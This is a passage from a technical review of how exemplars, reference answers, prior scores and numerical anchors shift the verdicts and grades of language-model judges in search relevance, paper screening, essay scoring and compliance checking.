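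These runs also mix two effects, because both the video model and the judge received the exemplar. NExT-QA exemplars tend to have long answers. According to Ahmad and colleagues, they encouraged longer answers from the video model, which helped on NExT-QA and hurt on MSVD-QA, where the correct answers are single words. A higher acceptance rate could therefore reflect better answers, a more lenient judge, or both. However, the account of longer answers is hard to reconcile with their statement that the answers in the 200-question samples were identical under every prompt. The 18-point spread measures how much an exemplar can change the whole pipeline's result, and the judge's share is unknown.

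The same problem affects another result that might seem to contradict the claim that exemplars only inflate. On the full MSVD-QA test, acceptance fell from 77.7 percent with no exemplars to between 66 and 69 percent with four, unless most of the four showed an accepted answer. The judge may have become stricter, or the video model may have written longer answers that matched the references less well.

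### Relevance judgments in search

Researchers who compare search engines need to know which documents are relevant to each query. Human assessors usually decide this, but they can often judge only a few documents. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes efforts to extend the judgments in MS MARCO, a collection with one human judgment per query and therefore only one available exemplar for each.

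Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, tested this situation directly. Human assessors judged the top three documents from each search system, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged those ranked fourth to tenth. The model's prompt contained either no example, a random judged document, or a random relevant one. The example always came from the same query as the document to be judged. Their collections included DL-19 and DL-20, which consist of short passages, and TREC-8, which has much longer documents.

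| Average F1 | DL-19 | DL-20 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| One random exemplar | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| One relevant exemplar | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

One exemplar clearly helped, and a relevant one helped more. It is less clear whether the judge became better at telling documents apart. F1 combines the two kinds of error into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

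where TP is the number of relevant documents the judge accepts, FP the number of irrelevant ones it accepts, and FN the number of relevant ones it rejects. Irrelevant documents that it correctly rejects do not count at all, so leniency alone can raise F1. Take 100 documents, 40 of them relevant. A judge with 60 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity has an F1 of 0.69. If it becomes more lenient, with 80 percent sensitivity and 75 percent specificity, its F1 rises to 0.74, although its d′ is about 1.5 in both cases. The extra gain from a relevant exemplar, 0.03 to 0.07, is small enough to come from a level shift of this kind.

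Other results in the paper suggest that the exemplars also conveyed something about the query. Otero and Parapar gave the judge all the documents that humans had judged irrelevant and none they had judged relevant. A judge that only copied the label would have missed more relevant documents. Yet in all three collections, F1 was higher than with no exemplars, and on TREC-8 it reached 0.78, compared with 0.65 when all the exemplars were relevant.

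They also had a model read the relevant documents and write a description of what the query required. The judge saw this description instead of the documents. F1 was 0.88 on DL-19 and 0.83 on TREC-8, at least as high as with the documents. The description contained no labelled examples to copy, so a judge can get much of the benefit of examples from a description of the standard they illustrate.

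The result with irrelevant exemplars makes sense if the judge had been accepting too much. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found that the same Llama model was too lenient when it judged Wikipedia articles without exemplars. It accepted 90 percent of the relevant articles in their 2009 collection but rejected only 30 percent of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. The figures were 61 and 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and 57 and 81 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The two OpenAI models have nearly the same d′, about 1.04, and differ only in strictness. An exemplar that makes a judge stricter could therefore improve Llama's verdicts but worsen those of either OpenAI model.

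When Otero and Parapar repeated the random one-exemplar condition ten times on DL-19, F1 for many queries changed substantially depending on which exemplar was drawn, a variation the averages don't show. They warn that a collection built this way could depend on arbitrary sampling decisions. Saha and colleagues cite McKechnie and colleagues, who compared seven ways of choosing exemplars for one Llama model and recommended using many from the same query. Long documents limit this approach. On TREC-8, F1 fell from 0.77 with one relevant exemplar to 0.73 with three.

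### Screening research papers

For someone reviewing a field of research, wrongly excluding a paper does much more harm than wrongly including one, because a person will read a wrongly included paper and throw it out, but nobody may ever look at a wrongly excluded one again. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, count every wrongly rejected paper as permanently lost when they estimate how much work a judge would save. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) reviewed earlier screening studies and checked whether each one acknowledged the difference between the two errors.

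An early test of exemplars for screening papers did not distinguish one exemplar from another. In *The Promise and Challenges of Using LLMs to Accelerate the Screening Process*, Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to screen 20 papers from a review on time pressure in software engineering. They chose difficult papers, half of which belonged in the review. Another 20 papers from the same review each served as a single exemplar.

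With one exemplar, the odds of a correct decision were 1.43 times as high as with none, enough to raise a judge's accuracy from 60 percent to about 68 percent. Four exemplars raised the odds by a factor of 1.33, even though the researchers had picked the four that worked best individually on the same 20 test papers.

The benefit also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Huotala and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state the inclusion criteria more clearly and broadly, the zero-shot judge improved by a factor of 1.32 over the original zero-shot prompt. Adding an exemplar to the new instructions reduced this factor to 1.03, which is almost no improvement. An exemplar may help most when the instructions leave the standard unclear, but a single set of 20 papers is too little to establish that.

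The paper breaks down errors by type only for zero-shot screening of 1,306 papers, in which GPT-4 excluded 98.9 percent of the irrelevant papers but missed half of the relevant ones. These models are now old, but the task remains difficult. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with seven older ones. The average correlation between the models' decisions and the correct ones rose only from 0.347 for the older models to 0.365 for the newer ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

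A larger study makes it possible to calculate both error rates. In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to screen papers for ten medical reviews. They compared prompts with no exemplars, with randomly chosen exemplars, and with exemplars similar to the paper being screened. To choose the similar exemplars, they grouped the papers by similarity and took one included and two excluded papers from each group. The specificities below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report for each review.

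| Average over ten reviews | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 46% | 89% | 60% |
| Random exemplars | 53% | 88% | 58% |
| Similar exemplars | 64% | 85% | 54% |

Precision is the share of included papers that belonged in the review. Similar exemplars made the judge more lenient, but they also seem to have improved its judgment. The average d′ rises from about 1.5 in the first row to about 1.7 in the last, and it rises in eight of the ten reviews.

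Two-thirds of the similar exemplars were exclusions, yet the judge included more papers. This is surprising if exemplars work mainly by making their own labels more likely. Perhaps seeing one relevant paper on the same subject helped the judge recognize others. The prompt with similar exemplars also told the judge to think step by step and to state its confidence. The step-by-step instruction is unlikely to explain the gain, since adding it to the zero-shot prompt left average sensitivity at 46 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test the confidence score separately.

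Whether such a shift is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose a review has 1,000 candidate papers, of which 110 are relevant, about the same share as in the study. At these average rates, a judge given similar exemplars would find roughly 20 relevant papers that the zero-shot judge would miss, and would wrongly include 36 more irrelevant ones. People take about 89 seconds to screen a paper, according to earlier work that Huotala and colleagues cite, so checking those 36 would take less than an hour. Most reviewers would accept that trade, but the judge with exemplars would still miss about 40 relevant papers.

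Changing a prompt's wording can produce the same trade-off even when the exemplars stay the same. Across 515 prompts, Adam and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 84 percent and specificity below 40 percent. Short zero-shot prompts tended to find more of the relevant papers, while details about the review, such as its selection criteria, raised F1. If an experiment both adds an exemplar and rewrites the instructions, researchers therefore cannot tell which change moved the threshold.

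A shift toward acceptance could have more serious consequences in hiring. If a judge with the error rates that Ahmad and colleagues measured on NExT-QA screened 1,000 job applications, 100 of them from suitable candidates, it would pass 68 suitable candidates and 341 unsuitable ones with balanced set B. With the accept-heavy set, it would pass 94 and 683, nearly doubling the number of applications for someone to read. Those error rates may not carry over to job applications, but they show the scale of the problem. Ahmad and colleagues note that people usually pick good cases as exemplars, so an employer could easily end up with the accept-heavy prompt. That prompt would benefit the 26 suitable candidates whom only the lenient judge would pass. In content moderation, where accepting a post means leaving it up, the same leniency would let through more of the posts that moderators wanted to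 stop.

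## Experiments on numerical grades

Numerical grades can show a shift in a judge's assessment of any answer, including shifts too small to change an accept-or-reject verdict. Li and colleagues report that a 4-point exemplar changed the scores of a financial advisory assistant's other answers, but this evidence is anecdotal, since they don't give even the direction of the shift. Later experiments produced numerical results, but they tested reference answers instead of exemplars.

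### Reference answers with scores attached

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B as judges. The judges scored 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench and 2,001 from FLASK, two collections that people had already scored, on a scale from 1 to 5. The baseline prompt contained a rubric but no reference answer. Other versions also included a reference answer to the same question, labelled with a score from 1 to 5. The 5-point references came with the collections. For each lower score, one OpenAI model wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description and another checked whether it fit. If it did not, they tried again.

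When the reference was worth 1 to 4 points, the judges tended to give scores close to it. This tendency was strongest in DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models. The judges scored the same answers each time, so differences in answer quality cannot explain why the scores changed with the reference.

The 5-point references did not cause a similar concentration of 5s. A full-mark reference may be more useful because a judge can use it to check what a weaker answer lacks. But these references came from a different source, and DeepSeek-V3 already gave more than half the answers a 5 without any reference, so its scores had less room to rise. Li and colleagues changed the text and the score together, and a cleaner test would attach different scores to the same text.

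They also counted how many of GPT-4o's scores differed from the baseline after each change to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | BiGGen Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| Rubric in random order | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 15.9% |
| Full-mark reference added | 45.5% | 45.6% |

Reordering the rubric adds no information, so any score it changes is a sign of instability. A reference answer adds a lot of information, so a flip may also be a correction, as when GPT-4o gives a fluent but wrong answer a 4, then lowers the score to 2 once the prompt includes the correct answer. Because the baseline had no reference, the 45.5 percent combines corrections like this with any anchoring on the number 5. It therefore doesn't show that a reference answer biases GPT-4o twice as much as a reordered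 rubric. Comparing the same reference with and without its score would separate the two effects.

At least some of the changes were improvements. Without a reference, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK. With a full-mark reference and a majority vote over three runs, it was 0.60 and 0.63. The voting may have contributed to the increase, but Li and colleagues report that full-mark references also gave some of the best correlations in single-run tests. Spearman correlation depends only on rank order, so these results would not show whether the reference raised or lowered all the scores together.

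The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, responded differently from the others. It changed 46.2 percent of its BiGGen Bench scores when the rubric ran from 5 down to 1, but only 36.5 percent when it received a full-mark reference.

### The mark on the last exemplar

An older experiment used actual exemplars. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had three versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score 72 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, on a five-point rubric. Experts had rated a third of the essays high, a third medium and a third low. The exemplars were marked 4, 3 or 2 to represent these levels.

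Yoshida tried every ordered combination of one, two or three high, medium or low exemplars, which makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 combinations. Three different draws of essays for each combination, plus one zero-shot prompt, gave 118 prompts and about 51,000 scores.

A regression then estimated how the score depended on the number of exemplars at each level and on the level of the last one. Its coefficients need converting, because Yoshida divided the scores by 5 and rescaled every variable to a standard deviation of 1. The variable for "the last exemplar is high" equals 1 in a third of the prompts and 0 in the rest, so its original standard deviation is √(⅓ × ⅔) ≈ 0.471. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the coefficient was 0.0150 for a high last exemplar and −0.0207 for a low one. Reordering the exemplars so that a high one comes last instead of a low one therefore raises the score by

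5 × (0.0150 + 0.0207) / 0.471 ≈ 0.38 points.

The same conversion works for the number of exemplars at each level, which has a standard deviation of 0.816. All figures below are in points on the five-point rubric.

| Model version | High exemplar last instead of low | One more high exemplar and one fewer low, same last level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | +0.27 | +0.01 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | +0.33 | +0.01 |
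| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | +0.38 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The last exemplar clearly affected the scores in GPT-3.5 but hardly at all in GPT-4. The label counts had little effect in either. Yoshida describes the significant count effects as majority label bias, but the largest difference in the right-hand column is in the opposite direction from what that bias would produce. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, replacing a high exemplar with a low one slightly raised the scores of other essays, which is contrast rather than copying.

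The layout of the prompt may have strengthened the effect of the last exemplar. The essay to be scored came first, followed by the rubric and the exemplars, so the last exemplar's mark came just before the model's own.

Whether a low or a high exemplar worked better in last place depended on whether the model already graded too generously or too harshly. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was too generous without exemplars, and its quadratic weighted kappa was about 0.09 higher when a low exemplar came last than when a high one did. The November version was too harsh, and its kappa was about 0.10 higher when a high exemplar came last. Yoshida warns that this explanation does not fit every result. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 did best with no exemplars.

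On average, the variables in the regression explained only 14 to 30 percent of the variation in an essay's score from prompt to prompt. Much of the rest may come from which essays served as exemplars, which Yoshida did not analyse. The regression also used only the prompts with three exemplars, so the 0.38-point figure is not an estimate of the effect of a single exemplar, which is both the last one and the only one.

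### Tests on newer models

The most similar newer test of the order effect is in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted 200 film reviews into five levels from very negative to very positive. Each prompt contained the same 25 labelled reviews, five for each level, in one of several orders. The share of predictions that changed in at least one order ranged from 10 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 33 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

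So GPT-3.5 was still sensitive to order. But these percentages count a review if any of the orders changed its label, so they are higher than they would be for a single reordering. They also don't show which way the labels changed, so we can't tell from them whether the models were following the last label.

Wang and colleagues also tried putting the labelled reviews after the one to be judged, much as in the TOEFL prompts. This lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 26 percentage points, the largest drop they observed. Qwen3-8B was 4.4 points more accurate with one example per level than with five, and 7.1 points more accurate with none. Predictions were much more stable when the scale had three levels instead of five; the share that changed with the order of the examples fell by 26 to 32 points.

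Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested even newer models and found that prompts with examples had little effect on an easy task and helped somewhat on a harder one. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. The simplest prompt had a short instruction and a scale. The longer ones had fuller instructions and examples on which human raters had largely agreed.

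For sentiment, agreement with the human ratings was 0.96 under every prompt, on a measure where 1 is perfect. For toxicity, agreement rose from 0.91 with the simplest prompt to 0.94 with the longest, and the average error in level fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The examples and the instructions changed together, so these results cannot show which of them helped.

### One exemplar with full marks

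Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, tested a prompt with a single marked exemplar, the case closest to the financial assistant's. GPT-4o used a detailed checklist with a maximum of 20 points to mark ten handwritten answers to a physics exam question about a stone thrown from a library roof. One version of the prompt added a student's answer that had earned full credit, with the scores that four instructors had given it.

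The same four instructors also marked the ten scripts. The table shows their average marks for five of the scripts, next to GPT-4o's averages over 16 runs, four at each of four randomness settings.

| Script | Instructors | GPT-4o, no exemplar | GPT-4o, one exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 17 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 10.6 |
| 19 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

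The best scripts kept their full marks, but the marks of lower-scoring scripts changed a lot, in both directions. Script 19's mark moved closer to the one the instructors gave, while script 20 now scored higher than script 18, which the instructors had marked more than 11 points above it.

Little of this shows in the average over all ten scripts, which was 15.8 for the instructors, 16.4 for GPT-4o without the exemplar and 14.8 with it. But the mean absolute error nearly doubled, from 1.6 to 3.1 points. Tang and colleagues also measured agreement among all five markers, including GPT-4o, on the scripts they classed as mid-level. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.77 and 0.90 without the exemplar and between −0.09 and 0.14 with it.

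Tang and colleagues suggest that a perfect exemplar made the model look for complete correctness and neglect partial credit. That would explain why scripts 17 and 18 lost marks, but not why script 20 gained them. Simple anchoring on the exemplar's mark of 20 would explain the gain but not the losses. GPT-4o's grades also became erratic. Repeated runs on script 20 had a standard deviation of about 6 to 7 points with the exemplar in the prompt, compared with 1 to 3 without it. If the exemplar was also a handwritten page, the model may sometimes have confused the two students' work.

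The experiment shows that one correct, honestly marked exemplar can make a judge much worse, even when the rubric is detailed. It used only ten scripts and one exemplar draw, so it cannot show how often this happens. Tang and colleagues recommend using exemplars from a range of performance levels.

### Exemplars near a grade boundary

An example of a perfect answer does little to show the boundary between a grade of 1 and a grade of 2. In *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that show it better. Their method, GUIDE, favours boundary pairs, which are two answers with similar wording but different marks.

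GUIDE starts from a pool of marked answers, each with an explanation of its mark. It measures how similar the texts are, then tries sets of 4 to 16 examples, adding or swapping in a similar answer from a neighbouring grade. A statistical model predicts which sets are worth testing, and GPT-4o-mini tests them by marking a separate batch of answers. GPT-4o-mini then uses the best set to write new explanations of why each answer deserves its mark and not the one above or below, and the search repeats. After five rounds, GUIDE uses the same final set to mark every new answer.

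Chu and colleagues compared GUIDE with other ways of choosing exemplars, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in every case. BRIDGE, an earlier method, also searches for a set of exemplars that produces accurate grades, but it does not look for boundary pairs. The physics answers received a 0 or 1 on each of 11 criteria, and the other answers received a mark from 0 to 2.

| Exact agreement with expert marks | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher education |
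|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars as supplied, if any | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| Exemplars most similar to the answer | 78% | 58% | 52% |
| BRIDGE | 90% | 76% | 66% |
| GUIDE | 92% | 80% | 71% |

In chemistry and teacher education, exemplars chosen only for their similarity to the answer being graded performed worse than the supplied ones, whereas similar exemplars improved the screening of research papers. In grading, two answers can share nearly all their words and differ in the one step that earns the mark, so a judge that copies the mark of the most similar exemplar will often be wrong.

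Most of GUIDE's advantage over the supplied exemplars also appears with BRIDGE, so that part probably comes from searching for a good set rather than from the boundary pairs. GUIDE's remaining lead over BRIDGE is 2 to 5 points. In chemistry it is 4 points, or roughly six of the about 140 answers in the test sets. Either the boundary pairs or the new explanations could be responsible for this lead, since GUIDE combines them.

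Chu and colleagues cite a drop in one-mark errors as evidence that boundary pairs work as intended. In chemistry, these errors fell from 31 percent with the supplied exemplars to 20 percent with GUIDE. But larger errors were rare under every method, so the drop is nearly the same result as the gain in accuracy. For physics, they report an error rate of 19 percent for BRIDGE, which is inconsistent with its 90 percent accuracy on a two-way decision. The case for boundary exemplars is promising, but a test would need to keep the explanations and the search the same and vary only how close the exemplars are to the boundary.

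### Learning the scale or copying the mark

A judge can use a graded exemplar to correct its idea of the scale, or it can simply drift toward the mark it has seen. Suppose the judge would give an answer the mark s without an exemplar. Let k be the exemplar's mark, and e the mark the judge would have given the exemplar itself. A judge that learns the scale notices that it differs from the human marker by k − e and adjusts every mark by that amount:

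t = s + (k − e).

A judge that copies moves some fraction w of the way toward k, whatever the exemplar says:

t = s + w(k − s).

If an exemplar is marked 4 and the judge would have given it a 5, a judge that learns from it lowers all its marks by one, so a 2 becomes a 1 and a 5 becomes a 4. With w at 0.25, a judge that copies turns the 2 into 2.5 and the 5 into 4.75, so the weak answer's mark rises instead of falling. If the judge agrees that the exemplar deserves a 4, it has no general leniency or harshness to correct, and any pull toward 4 is copying.

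None of the experiments above reports e, which would have taken one extra run per exemplar to measure. Some explanations can still be ruled out without it. Changing the order of three exemplars leaves every k and e the same, so the 0.38-point shift in GPT-3.5 cannot come from what the exemplars show about the scale. The changes in GPT-4o's physics marks fit neither formula, because both would have kept the scripts in the same order.

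Model judges are often poorly calibrated to the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose essay scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with people who rated AI-written work from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1 percent of the responses acceptable, while the share accepted by the judges ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent, although every judge ordered pairs of responses better than chance.

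A model may misread what the numbers on a scale mean. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the judges they tested rated toxicity an average of 0.31 points too high on a scale from −3 to 3. They think the models read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. The error shrank with the longer prompts, as one would expect if the examples and instructions made the scale clearer. The rest of the prompt matters too. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in a bioinformatics course, models graded too strictly with only a rubric and too leniently with only graded examples. Using both gave the best results.

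Exemplars can correct the level of a model's grades without improving their order. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), exemplars brought essay marks much closer to the human scale but left the ranking no better than chance. Lyu and Thompson found the reverse with a model that had extra training on workers' ratings. When they changed its prompt to include exemplars and show several responses together, it ordered individual responses better, but its average scores for tasks and occupations agreed less well with the workers'. Since several parts of the prompt changed at once, the exemplars may not be the cause.

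A judge can learn the scale from an exemplar only because it sees both the work and its mark. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave their judge an earlier score without a marked example, so nothing showed what that score meant.

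## Experiments with an earlier score and no example

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether a score without an example can shift a model's judgments. They had eight models mark the same 20 answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 had written the answers, under instructions to be competent but not exceptional. There were five answers each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions.

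Each judge saw every answer in three prompts. The first contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added a notice that the answer was a revision. The third also added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random "prior score" below 4. The prior scores were all failing because the experiment imitated software that sends only failed work back for revision. The experiment made 100 calls per combination at each of four randomness settings, or 192,000 in total, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

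The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
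| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though the drop was tiny for two of them. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied a lot between answers. The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error.

The size of the shift does not reliably predict how many decisions change. Gemma's scores fell less than a third as much as the smallest Llama model's, but its acceptance rate fell more, presumably because more of its scores were just above 4. Averaged across all judges, scores fell by about 0.3 points for creative writing, factual questions and summaries, but by only 0.05 for code review.

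### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's marks for one piece of creative writing. The marks averaged 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full block. The researchers also recorded the probability of each possible first digit of the mark. With the plain prompt, the probability was 93 percent for "5" and 7 percent for "4". With the full block, practically all the probability was on "4", whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

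Kapetanovic and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's response as threshold-like, because its mark seems to depend on whether a failing score is present and hardly at all on the value of that score. If the model had been adjusting its mark toward the earlier score, a 1.0 should have moved the mark more than a 3.9. A judge might respond this way if it treated the block as a sign that something was wrong with the answer. The smallest Llama model showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger ones showed almost no response.

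The digit probabilities are weaker evidence for this than they seem. An average of 4.36 means that GPT-4.1 was giving fractional marks, but the probe covers only the digit before the decimal point, so it could miss a gradual effect of the earlier score on the digits after it. GPT-4.1 did respond gradually on another text, a summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test remedies. Each extra point in the earlier score raised its mark for that summary by 0.267.

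This figure can serve as w in the copying formula, t = s + w(k − s), with the earlier score as k. For the summary, the mark without an earlier score (s) was 4.245, and the four earlier scores averaged 2.475. With w at 0.267, the formula predicts an average mark of 3.77, and the actual average was 3.82. For the creative writing, where s was 5, the same w gives these marks:

| Earlier score | Predicted mark |
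|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.93 |
| 2.0 | 4.20 |
| 3.0 | 4.47 |
| 3.9 | 4.71 |

Their average is 4.33, close to the actual 4.36, and all but the lowest begin with a 4. Gradual copying therefore fits both texts about as well as a threshold does. The average mark at each earlier score would distinguish between the two explanations.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that the third condition added an attempt number and changed the layout of the block. An answer on its fourth attempt has presumably failed three times, which might make a judge harsher even without a score. They suggest comparing the block with an otherwise identical one that contains an irrelevant number. Researchers could also test every combination of the fields, as Valencia-Clavijo did with the parts of an estimation prompt. Every earlier score was a failing one, so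 the experiment cannot show whether an earlier score of 5 would have raised the marks.

If earlier scores vary for reasons unrelated to the current text, the effect does more than shift all scores by the same amount. On the fitted line for the summary, GPT-4.1 would give the same text about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0, which would fail, and 4.2 after an earlier score of 3.9, which would pass.

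### Earlier labels in a compliance check

Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had classified 49.66 percent of the items correctly. GPT-4.1 then classified them with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

The first group consisted of the 222 items that the older model had got wrong, and the supplied label was the wrong one that model had actually given. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62 percent of these errors (48) when it saw no earlier label, 22.97 percent with a revision notice alone, and 11.26 percent (25) with the full block.

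The older model had got the other 219 items right. For these, Kapetanovic and colleagues supplied a wrong label picked at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26 to 68.49 percent. Of the 167 items that it classified correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong label in the prompt on 17 (10.18 percent).

They also tried two additions to the prompt. One told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion step by step before deciding, and the other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details.

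| Prompt | Earlier errors corrected, without and with label | Accuracy on the other items, without and with label | Correct verdicts changed to the supplied label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.6%, 11.3% | 76.3%, 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Step by step | 36.9%, 22.5% | 68.0%, 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 29.7%, 22.5% | 74.4%, 74.4% | 4.3% |

In the first group, the warning roughly doubled the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected despite seeing the wrong label, and in the second it removed the average loss of accuracy. Step-by-step analysis also led to more corrections in the first group, but it made GPT-4.1 less accurate in the second, even when it saw no label.

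Neither step-by-step analysis nor the warning reduced the effect on the numerical marks for the summary. The earlier scores lowered GPT-4.1's average mark by 0.43 points with the plain prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step analysis and 0.46 with the warning. The warning stopped the mark from depending on the size of the earlier score, but the mark was still lower than with no earlier score. This is better evidence than the digit probabilities provide that the presence of the block alone can lower a mark. However, the numerical test used only one text, so the difference in results between the two tasks may have little to do with one using numbers and the other categories.

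Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to ignore information can increase that information's effect. They asked GPT-4.1 for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Adding the person's race and gender shifted the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.85 from the decision without these details. When they told the model to ignore race and gender, the average shift grew to 4.64.

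### Anchoring in estimates, and newer models

Earlier research had found similar resistance to instructions when models estimated quantities. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from a forecasting game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on Sunday afternoon. Each prompt included a background fact, such as the previous Sunday's temperature. Some prompts also included a low or a high number, either a recent extreme or someone's prediction.

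Other people's predictions had the most consistent effect. On one question, two predictions were 16 units apart, and GPT-4o's average answers after seeing one or the other were 15.3 apart. Telling it to ignore the prediction did not narrow this gap (15.6), and neither did having it reason step by step (15.9). Showing GPT-4 both predictions together worked better. When they lay on either side of its original answer, its new answer was close to the original.

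Lou and Sun also calculated an anchoring index, which is the difference between the median answers after the high and low numbers, divided by the difference between those numbers. It is 0 if the numbers have no effect and 1 if the answers move as far as the numbers do. GPT-4's average was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who had answered the same questions. A high index does not always indicate a mistake, because somebody with no better information about Sunday's weather might reasonably follow a forecast.

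*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presented the same numbers either as random or as coming from a reliable source. The questions had factual answers, and the numbers were one and a half times too high or too low. Random numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. The small Qwen3-8B followed them almost completely, with an index of about 0.95 on a logarithmic version of the scale.

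The newer models may resist anchors partly because they already know the answers. Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew too many of the answers for a formal test of anchoring. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median index of 0 for gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, which the model could not know, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01. A model grading an essay falls between these cases, because it can read the essay but has no correct mark to recall. Low anchoring on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an earlier score when it grades.

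Longer reasoning does not seem to make models much less sensitive to a number in the prompt. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on five of the managerial decisions from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Including a number in the question moved every model's average choice toward that number, by 11 to 20 percent of the length of the scale. The effect did not reliably shrink as the models used more reasoning tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was also among the judges whose marks fell in the experiment with earlier scores.

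Other people's verdicts can have a much larger effect. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), judges chose between two answers after reading a false statement that most people favoured the worse one. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73 to 37 percent on one set of human preferences, but changed by no more than 10 points on multiple-choice questions in four academic subjects. This difference may be partly because a claim about what most people prefer is more relevant to a question about preferences than to a chemistry problem.

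### When an earlier score deserves weight

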